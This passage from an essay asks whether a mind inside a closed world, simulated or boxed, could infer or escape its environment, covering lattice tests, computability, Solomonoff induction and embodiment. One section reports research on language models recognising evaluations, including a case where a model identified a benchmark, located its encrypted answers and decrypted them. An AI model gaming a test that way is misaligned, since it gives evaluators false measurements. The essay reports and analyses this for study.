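Beane and colleagues assumed that our universe is an early simulation on a cubic grid, made with the method that takes the least computation, without the usual corrections. Such a grid has preferred directions, so a particle moving along an edge of the cubes has a slightly different relation between energy and momentum from one moving along a diagonal. The difference is far too small to see at low energies, but it grows as the particle's wavelength approaches the grid spacing. The best place to look for it is therefore in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known.

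The grid also limits how much energy a particle can have, and a finer grid allows more. Cosmic rays do become scarce above about 10¹¹ GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy stored in a proton's mass), but physicists can explain this without a grid, because such fast particles lose energy when they collide with the microwave background. Still, the grid must be fine enough to allow the cosmic ray energies we observe, so its spacing can be at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 10⁻²⁷ metres. Precision measurements of the electron and the muon, its heavier relative, gave limits at least 250 times weaker.

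If the grid causes the cut-off in cosmic-ray energies, the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the grid spacing is much smaller than 10⁻²⁷ metres, collisions with the microwave background remove the particles that would have revealed it. A grid could therefore have a wide range of spacings and escape detection by this method, because 10⁻²⁷ metres is tens of millions of times larger than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space to fail.

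A cubic pattern would not by itself show that anyone is running a simulation. Space might be naturally grainy or, as Beane and colleagues mention, an unknown background field might break the symmetry by picking out a direction. To infer a simulation, you would need a reason to think that simulators would use a cubic grid and nature would not. Finding no pattern would prove even less. Beane and colleagues concede that physicists already know how to correct for most effects of the grid, so only the earliest universe simulations would be likely to lack such corrections. They also mention a suspicion they cannot test, that the small energy of empty space is a rounding error in a value the simulator meant to set to zero.

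They are still hopeful that the inhabitants could, in principle, find out. If the simulators have finite resources, their grid cannot be infinitely fine, and some trace of it must exist at some scale. But the inhabitants may never be able to build an instrument that reaches that scale.

### What computability theory adds

David Wolpert, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, approached the question through the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with as much memory as it needs. Many physicists suppose that such a machine could calculate the future value of anything we can measure, given enough information about the present. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) calls this supposition the physical Church-Turing thesis and works out what follows if it is true, without assuming that it holds in our universe. If it is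 true, some program would output every measurement we will ever make, so no experiment can rule out that our measurements are outputs of a program. This is observational equivalence again, derived this time from a claim about physics.

He then adds a second supposition, that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. If one universe contains such a computer and a second obeys the physical Church-Turing thesis, the first can simulate the second. Wolpert proves that the two can even be the same universe, so we might be in a simulation that we ourselves run. The computer can do this even though it seems it would have to simulate itself simulating itself without end. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that one can write programs that use their own complete text, and such a program can compute the next stretch of its universe's history, including its own part in it. The simulation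 runs late, so if you watched it on a screen, you would see an earlier version of yourself watching an earlier screen. The person on the screen could not find out by any experiment that he is the one on the screen. Wolpert also says it is meaningless to ask which of the two is really you.

Wolpert also derives from Rice's theorem that many general questions about simulations are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly. The theorem says that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues that an artificial intelligence cannot compute certain facts about how it is being simulated, and conjectures that proving that our own universe is a simulation is undecidable.

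These results don't rule out that the inhabitants of a particular simulation could discover they are in one. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. Similarly, there may be no general method for telling simulated worlds from others, yet the inhabitants of a particular world might still find a message in the sky. In the strict sense, a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. The conjecture would need to mean something else, such as that no proof exists from a particular set of axioms, and it would have to specify those axioms.

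In earlier work reported in Scientific American, Wolpert argued that whatever the laws of physics are, a universe's inhabitants can never learn some facts about it by experiment or computation. His argument applies to unsimulated universes too, so ignorance about one's universe is not a sign of being in a simulation.

### Does undecidability rule a simulation out?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar mathematics. They claim that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

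Faizal and colleagues treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, meaning a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. The theory must be consistent and able to express arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to be physical facts, for instance about the detailed states of black holes. They argue that physics needs something beyond computation because the axioms cannot yield these facts. They add a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true without deriving them by any algorithm, and say that nature contains something corresponding to it. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would have to leave this part out. They conclude that our universe is not a simulation.

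Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short paper from a personal research project, answers with the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet a cheap computer can run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to work out the next step. Gödel's theorem limits what anyone can prove about a system, but running the game does not require proving anything about its distant future. Redden argues that the same holds for physics unless nature has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has shown that it does.

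Commenters in *Universe can't be a simulation*, a forum discussion, made the same point about the Game of Life. They also objected to the paper's reliance on the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer could reach. That argument is very controversial, so it can give a proof little support.

Faizal and colleagues offer evidence from physics, such as a proof that no algorithm can decide for every quantum system of a certain kind whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But such results are about general methods for infinite families of idealised systems, often infinitely large ones. Wolpert notes that no experiment could measure the properties in question, so the results do not conflict with the idea that a computer could predict everything we observe.

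Faizal and colleagues also make a mistake about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. They say that a theory cannot settle any sentence whose complexity is above a certain bound, but a theory can easily prove that an enormous random number equals itself, however complex that sentence is. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a different limit, which is that a theory cannot show of any particular string that its complexity is above a certain bound.

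In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026), the physicist Aatif Kaisar Khan defends the paper as an important contribution, but he has written with two of its authors before, so his support is not disinterested. Redden's objection seems decisive as things stand. Faizal and colleagues define their truth predicate so that no algorithm can reproduce it, then infer that no algorithm can reproduce a universe that contains it. They would still have to show that our universe contains it. Even then, they would have ruled out only simulation by an ordinary computer, and a universe with non-computable physics might contain machines that can do what ordinary computers can't.

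### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch argues against the simulation hypothesis in *It from Qubit* (2004), although Faizal and colleagues list him among those who have advanced it. A universal computer can run any program that another universal computer can run, so you cannot work out from a program's behaviour what its hardware is made of. If our world were software, we could never understand the physics of the machine that runs it. Deutsch therefore thinks that accepting the hypothesis means giving up on explanation in science, because our laws of physics would result from laws in another world that we have no way to study.

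The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder similarly complains, in a post that Aaronson quotes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, that "the programmer did it" explains nothing and takes us back to mythology. Whatever physicists discovered, one could say that the programmer wanted it that way.

This is a good reason not to use the simulation hypothesis to explain particular facts. Physicists who attribute a puzzling result to the programmer will stop looking for its cause, and will usually have missed something. It is a weaker reason to think the hypothesis false. People in a simulation who rejected the idea because it explained nothing would be wrong, even if their methods were sensible. Bostrom also derives the hypothesis from beliefs about how many simulated people there are, not from its ability to explain anything we see. Similarly, you might conclude that you probably have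 a gene because it is common, without using it to explain anything about yourself.

Deutsch's point about hardware also relies on an idealisation, because universal computers are interchangeable if they have unlimited memory and time, and real machines have neither. The lattice that Beane and colleagues looked for would be evidence of such finite resources. A perfect simulation would contain no such evidence, so the choice between hypotheses would depend on their prior probabilities. Anyone who gives less credence to hypotheses that multiply unexplained machinery can use Deutsch's complaint to lower the prior for simulation. Bostrom's followers will answer that the count of simulated observers should raise it again, and no experiment will settle the disagreement.

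### Language models and tests

No one has measured whether the inhabitants of a simulation can find out that they are in one, but researchers have measured something loosely similar in language models. Developers test these models on artificial tasks before and after release, and a model may be able to tell such a test from a real request.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked models to judge how likely each one was to come from a test, and scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group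 scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, than on ordinary chat.

Other measurements count what models write unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. This differs from Needham's measure because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a trial on 1,266 hard questions that require searching the web. On two of them, the model guessed that it was in a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

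A model that recognises a test has not done what a simulated person would have to do to discover an outside world. The model learned from human text that includes descriptions of tests, actual test questions and much ordinary conversation, so it can compare a new prompt with examples of both kinds. A person who has spent her whole life in one simulation has no unsimulated world to compare it with. Needham and colleagues could also check the models' answers because they knew where every transcript came from, whereas nobody has a similar record for checking a guess about whether our universe is simulated.

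The comparison with a perfect simulation would need a different experiment, in which researchers presented exact copies of real requests as tests, with nothing else changed. The model would receive the same words in both cases and give them the same ratings on average, so its AUC would be 0.5 however intelligent it was.

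## How much a mind can infer about the world from very little data

A mind cannot learn about the outside world, however intelligent it is, if nothing it observes depends on that world. If a little data from outside gets in, a more intelligent mind may infer more from the same data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people badly underestimate how much more it could infer.

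The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as they are here. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second. Each change is by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record every brightening or dimming as one bit. After about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, and the changes stop.

The stream is very redundant. Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so the scientists arrange the stream as a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, their two leading theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that follow simple rules like those of the Game of Life. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, the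 scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects but none of the leading automaton theories. A third grid reveals accelerations, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders think far more slowly than people do and don't know how much people work out between grids.

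Yudkowsky accepts that inference has limits. A single bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far higher than people imagine. Three uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, which could be enough to single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power of 22 million. Showing that a few frames are too little data therefore requires considering what the bits are correlated with, not just how many there are.

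### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's most disputed example is a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' theorem and watches the world through a webcam. He claims it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple," though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Suppose the apple's centre is 100 pixels below the top of the picture in the first frame, 104 in the second and 112 in the third. The apple moved 4 pixels and then 8, so its speed rose by 4 pixels per frame. This second difference, 4 pixels per frame squared, is the only information about its acceleration in the three positions.

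To convert the apple's acceleration of 4 pixels per frame per frame into physical units, you need to know how many metres one pixel covers at the apple's distance (s) and how many frames the camera takes per second (f). The acceleration is then 4sf². If a pixel covers 0.98 millimetres and the camera takes 50 frames per second, the acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared, the value on Earth. If a pixel covers 0.65 millimetres and the camera takes 25 frames per second, it is about 1.6, the value on the Moon. An apple 82 pixels wide could therefore be an 8-centimetre apple on Earth or a 5.3-centimetre apple on the Moon. Anyone who knew the usual size of apples and the speed of the camera could tell which, but this mind has seen only the film and so cannot.

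Three positions also do not show that the acceleration is constant. If it is, the apple will move 12 pixels next and reach 124. If its speed doubles with every frame, it will move 16 and reach 128. A fourth frame would be enough to tell these two laws apart, but some other laws are too similar for any webcam to distinguish. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of the distance from the Earth's centre instead of the square. If both laws gave the same pull at the start of a one-metre fall, the apple's positions at the end would differ by about 26 nanometres, less than a thirty-thousandth of a pixel.

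In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, interprets Yudkowsky's claim as being about what the evidence supports. On this reading, three frames of a falling apple should put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the mind's list of hypotheses, and one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass should make general relativity fairly likely.

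titotal grants that the first few frames would teach such a mind a great deal. If the apple turns as it falls, the marks near its middle shift further across the picture than the marks near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. The mind could infer from this that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly. Once it is clear that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty.

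Newton's law also predicts that all masses attract each other, which the film seems to contradict, because two apples that fall side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. The attraction is too small to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of this distance, apparently by treating the force as the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance inside a cage that kept out draughts.

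A mind that had seen only apples could explain their fall more simply than Newton did. Perhaps the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres outside the picture.

The spaceship partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. One of Einstein's starting points was that people in a closed room cannot tell by dropping things whether the room is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. A mind that noticed that both explanations fit the film would have found one of the main ideas behind general relativity, but it would still have no evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a millionth of a pixel over a fall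 of a thousand pixels. Astronomers distinguished the theories by measuring a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about half a thousandth of a degree.

titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics. The programs behind them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about how they came to exist. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the artists copied real apples, and that a mind might ask what sort of universe contains people who draw apples. But people who draw could exist under many different laws of physics. The inhabitant of a simulation has this problem with everything she sees.

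### Data that can separate one law from another

More film of the same kind may not help. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object in a circular orbit. The pull towards the centre could fall with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as the pull of a spring does. In units where both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so you could not work out which law is true even from a perfect, infinitely long recording.

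If you release the object at rest from a distance of 2, the pull is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like law. Yuan and Liu calculate how many releases an experimenter needs if each one yields a single noisy measurement of distance. If the typical error is 0.1 units and the distance is measured 0.4 time units after release, twelve releases reduce the chance of choosing the wrong law to below 1 per cent. The chance of error stays at 50 per cent however many times the experimenter repeats the circular orbit.

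Yuan and Liu also prove a general result for classes of possible worlds that meet certain mathematical conditions. An experimenter can recover the true law to any desired accuracy exactly when, for every two different laws in the class, some available experiment distinguishes them. They treat unknown instruments as a separate obstacle. In some systems, a large motion measured by a weak sensor gives the same readings in every experiment as a small motion measured by a strong one, so an experimenter who doesn't know how the sensor scales its readings needs a reference of known size. The apple film has the same problem, and a ruler in the picture would establish the length scale.

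A mind in a closed environment can experiment on its own world, but usually has to take whatever data arrive from outside. It can still learn from those data if conditions outside vary on their own. Astronomers couldn't move the planets, but they could compare the Sun's pull at different distances because the planets have different orbits. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story benefit in the same way when objects in the later grids begin to move.

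### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Yudkowsky's standard for the best possible use of data is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It assigns every program that could generate the data a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as data arrive.

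Suppose the stream so far is 0101. A 10-bit program that repeats "01" for ever fits it, and so does a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 16 times the weight. If no other programs fitted, the method would give a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, that the next symbol is 0. The next symbol then rules out one of the two programs.

Some sources are random, so a hypothesis in general is a program that computes a probability for every possible stream. Write ν(x) for the probability that a hypothesis ν gives to a stream x, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(ν)), which amounts to the same method up to a constant factor. The method's own probability for x is the weighted sum

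M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Let μ be the true source of a stream of zeros and ones. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite stream, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after he introduced the method. The argument is short:

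1. The true source is one of the hypotheses in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).
2. It follows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is.
3. The expected value of this logarithm equals the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. Relative entropy is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
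4. For a symbol with two possible values, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities of a 1.
5. Twice the total squared error is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, and dividing by two gives the bound.

If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000, even if the stream never ends.

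The guarantee is strong for a long stream but much weaker for three frames. A program that generates the film has to specify the apple's shape, the lighting and the camera as well as the laws of physics. If this takes a million bits, the bound allows about 35 million errors of 0.1, which is more than one for each of the film's 22 million bits.

The guarantee also covers only predictions of the stream. Suppose one program describes our universe and another describes the same universe with an extra planet, too far away to ever affect what the camera records. Both programs predict the same frames, so no frame will ever change the ratio of their weights. If the extra planet adds 40 bits to the program, that program will always have about a trillionth of the other's weight, even if the planet exists. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, you can make good predictions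 without identifying the true source. A mind could therefore predict its simulated world almost perfectly and be entirely wrong about the computer that runs it.

Solomonoff induction assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis before any data arrive. An ideal reasoner using it would therefore be considering general relativity before the first frame of the apple, which makes the weak version of Yudkowsky's claim trivially true for such a reasoner. How much weight the theory would have is a more interesting question. Shorter programs get more weight, so a program that simply makes a red shape accelerate down the screen has much more initial weight than one that contains Einstein's equations, a planet and a camera. On the other hand, a short program for the laws of physics would eventually produce apples, grass and sunlight, and might be shorter than one that describes the whole picture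 piece by piece. It would also have to specify where in the universe the camera is, which could take a great many bits. Neither Yudkowsky nor titotal calculates which program would be shorter, and the stronger version of the claim depends on the answer.

How much a mind could infer would also depend on what it already knew. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) considers a reasoner who favours new theories that agree with well-tested older ones. This reasoner would have strongly disfavoured general relativity if judging it against the physics of 1900, but would have favoured it, even before the decisive tests, if judging it against special relativity. Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory in which nothing travels faster than light, came out of decades of work on light and electricity, so Einstein had far more to reason from than falling objects.

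No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to handle infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing anything. Real systems can only approximate it, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an approximation can be excellent on average but terrible in particular worlds. If worlds are drawn at random according to their weights, one whose shortest program has 30 bits turns up about once in a billion draws, so a predictor can be wrong about that world repeatedly with little effect on its average score. In the worst case, its total squared error in a world μ grows in proportion to 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. The exact method's error grows at most in proportion to K(μ).

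### What trained networks learn from sequences

In the online discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, readers of Yudkowsky looked for real systems that support his claim. They considered a program that had found physical laws in data. One commenter objected that its designers had set it to search for conserved quantities and had chosen a situation where this would work. Yudkowsky apparently agreed that the program did not support his claim, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo."

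Researchers later tested whether a network could find the structure behind its data without being told to look for it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. They also trained small networks, called probes, that could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

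Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a standard map of how similar colours look to people with the way language models trained only on text represent colour words. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. So a model can recover some of the structure of colour vision from text. But the people who wrote the text could see, and a map of similarities doesn't show what any colour looks like.

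A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to learn anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for such use with planetary motion. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict each planet's next position, which it did almost perfectly. They then gave it a small sample of the true gravitational forces and trained it further to predict the rest.

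The network predicted the forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law. Unlike the apple film, the network's data were sufficient to determine the law of gravity, but the network failed to extract it.

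Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random, trained a model on a few examples and checked its answers for other games. A model that represents games as boards should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The models trained to predict moves tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, as you might expect, since that training rewarded only next-move prediction.

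Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise to the training data to make the network's long predictions more stable.

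The network still did not learn a Newtonian model when given 100 past positions. Probes recovered the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly, but recovered the gravitational force less well. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. When Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the last two positions, the result reversed, and the probes recovered the force almost perfectly. The ellipse-fitting network still predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

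This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can represent a physical force, but the designers gave it a lot of help. In Newton's physics the last two positions determine the next one, so the restriction built part of the answer into the network. Every orbit also had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. The probes could find the force only because the researchers already knew what to look for.

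Bad predictions can mislead researchers too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of networks that generate video, warns that a wrong video does not necessarily mean the network has failed to learn the physical law. Someone who knew Newton's laws perfectly would still predict the wrong path for a ball if they misjudged its speed.

These networks are far from superintelligent, and a stronger learner might have found Newton's law in the same orbits. The apple claim would also be difficult to test on today's large language models. A model shown three frames of a falling apple might well mention general relativity, but it would have learned the theory from books. A fair test would need a very capable model trained without any physics.

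## The argument that intelligence needs a body and an open world

Yudkowsky's webcam scenario starts with a fully formed superintelligence and doesn't explain how it became so intelligent. Heylighen doubts that any mind could become that intelligent in a closed environment. His *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, one of the 26 articles Chalmers answered in 2012, argues against Chalmers's suggestion that people might raise AI in a virtual world. Heylighen thinks an AI raised there would be too limited to be superintelligent, let alone to manipulate its makers.

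He argues that intelligence is continuous adaptation to an environment and requires rich contact with it. A mind also needs values to judge what matters, and it gets them from evolution, culture and experience. In his view, a system that only works on itself soon stops improving. He therefore concludes that superhuman intelligence will take the form of a worldwide network of people and machines.

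### Contact with an environment

Heylighen argues against the idea that intelligence is an ability to reason that a brain or a program could exercise anywhere. He sides with researchers on embodied cognition, who hold that thinking depends on having a body and using it. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it always seems to rise at a steady rate. If she adjusts her speed whenever it doesn't, she will arrive where the ball comes down. Each step changes what she sees, and what she sees determines her next step. This is easier than estimating the ball's speed and angle and calculating where it will land.

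Heylighen stresses bandwidth, the number of bits a connection carries per second, because loops like this need a lot of information quickly. A person typing 40 words a minute sends a computer fewer than 30 bits per second, while a webcam that takes 50 small colour frames per second produces about 370 million before compression. Most of the webcam's bits are redundant, so the difference in useful information is smaller than these figures suggest.

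Being able to act may matter more than bandwidth. Yuan and Liu's experimenter could tell two laws of attraction apart by releasing an object from rest, but not by watching an endless film of its circular orbit. This supports Heylighen's view that a mind has to intervene in its world to learn. The same calculation holds for an object in a simulation, so the example doesn't show that this world must be the outside world.

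A mind in rich contact with the world can notice far more than it can use. Someone who walks into a kitchen could count the tiles or estimate the volume of the kettle, but she looks for bread if she is hungry and at the cooker if she smells gas. On Heylighen's account, people's priorities come from evolution, which gave them hunger and fear, from their culture, where they learned what to admire, and from their own experience. A sealed program has no such history, so it would have no reason to take up one problem instead of another and no way to tell whether a change to itself was an improvement.

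Heylighen therefore expected an isolated AI to be little more than an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to a narrow range of problems. Such a program might diagnose blood infections well but be useless for anything its rules don't cover.

### What a working vat would need

In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson reach a related conclusion by asking what surgeons would actually have to build to put a brain in a vat. They defend the enactive approach, which holds that a mind arises from a living thing's efforts to maintain itself and deal with its surroundings.

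A brain in a vat would first need a blood supply. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and each part of it needs more blood when it becomes more active, so the vat would have to adjust the supply from moment to moment. When the brain needs more glucose, it also triggers hormones that make muscle and fat take up less, which leaves more in the blood. A vat without muscle, fat or glands would need substitutes that respond to the brain in the same way, so the brain and the vat would control each other.

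The computer would also have to change the picture whenever the brain tried to move its eyes, as moving real eyes would. Other organs do some of the work that people credit to the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an experiment in which researchers let infant ferrets hear through virtual copies of adult ears. The way ferrets' brains represent the location of sounds changes as the animals grow up, and the experiment suggested that these changes came entirely from the growth of structures such as the outer ear.

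Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would have to be a substitute body that regulates the brain, lets the brain regulate it, and acts in the world. They call this a null hypothesis, meaning people should assume it until someone shows otherwise.

The hypothesis concerns consciousness, and it is controversial even there. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the body may help cause conscious experience without being part of that experience. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody yet knows how to tell these two roles apart in a system where every part constantly affects every other. If they are right, it is an open question whether the body is part of consciousness.

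Cosmelli and Thompson's argument does less to show that a sealed mind could not be intelligent. A program needs only a working computer, not the glucose and responsive blood supply that neurons need. Cosmelli and Thompson give good reasons to think that a brain needs a body to interact with, and that the body needs surroundings. They doubt that a supercomputer could imitate all this by stimulating nerve endings, but they do not show that the surroundings have to be real. A system containing the brain, a substitute body and a simulated world could still be closed.

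### Whether thought requires senses

The idea that a mind without senses cannot think is much older than computers. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a program come to mean anything, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He held that symbols need a causal connection to the environment through senses, so that "red" means red only if it is grounded in seeing red. Thirty years later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence, because it cannot connect its words to the world.

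Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without ever having had senses or even mental images. The philosopher Avicenna described something close to one in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not feel each other, and claimed that this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers's own example is an AI with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

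A being like this is conceivable, and Chalmers holds that it is therefore possible unless someone can give a reason why not. He considers several possible reasons, including the embodied and enactive theories of mind, and gives the same answer to each. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thought depends on the senses, the body or the environment, and a strong version, in which all thought does. Only the strong version would rule out a pure thinker, but the evidence supports the weak one. For instance, Putnam's arguments make it plausible that thinking about water requires some contact with the world, but they give little reason to think the same is true of thinking about the number two.

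Heylighen could accept all this, because his claim is about how minds become intelligent. A pure thinker built fully formed would not have had to develop. Even Chalmers thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never come to think, at least with present medicine. So the possibility of pure thinkers shows that a mind could do arithmetic in complete isolation, but leaves open whether it could develop that ability from a simpler start.

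### Building in the body and the world

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says that even if bodies and cultures are crucial to intelligence, designers can include them. They could give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. He concedes that simulating the environment as well may take more computing power than simulating a brain alone. He roughly estimates two centuries for the brain and adds one more for embodiment and surroundings, though he says the estimate is not science.

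A robot in our world would not be sealed, so only the simulated option is relevant to a mind in a closed environment. Heylighen's side can reasonably reply that if intelligence needs a world with weather, tools, rivals and jokes, the builders have to supply them, and the sealed mind owes much of its success to what they put in.

In his original article, Chalmers also admits that simulating anything close to a whole physical world would take an enormous amount of processing. He expects this to limit any intelligence explosion inside a virtual world, at least while our own computers are limited. Vazza estimates that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate even a coarse version of the Earth, and this limit would apply to us as the designers. We could greatly reduce the processing needed by leaving out everything the AI would never notice. We could also run the AI's mind separately from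 a world with simple physics, but then the AI could not improve its own machinery unless we gave it special access.

However, the builders may not have to put in everything that the sealed mind later finds. The Earth as a whole is close to being a closed informational environment, and intelligence developed in it. Sunlight brings in energy but no instructions for building an eye or a brain. The Moon raises tides and meteorites occasionally cause destruction, but most of what living things have had to adapt to was already on Earth, and much of it was other living things. Intelligence needed a large and varied enough world, but little information from outside it.

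The Earth is a poor guide to how small such a world could be. Intelligence took a whole planet and roughly four billion years to evolve, and luck may have played a part. Chalmers discusses Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who wonders about it will be in a place where it did. He agrees with them that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence that it evolves easily. He also responds to the worry that evolution may be too complex to imitate, saying that artificial evolution could take a quite different route from ours. He would be surprised if intelligence required complexity that people could not reproduce within centuries. That is reasonable, but it is a guess about how much of the Earth's history was necessary.

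### Where goals come from

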